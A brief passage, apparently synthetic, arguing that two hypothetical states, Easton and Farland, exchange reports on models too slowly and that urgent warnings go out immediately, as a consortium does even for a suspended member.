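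Exchanging reports one at a time is also slow. If the two states need a month to check each pair, the tenth exchange finishes after ten months, when some of the models may no longer be in use. Easton should therefore send urgent warnings to Farland immediately, just as the consortium sends them even to a suspended member.
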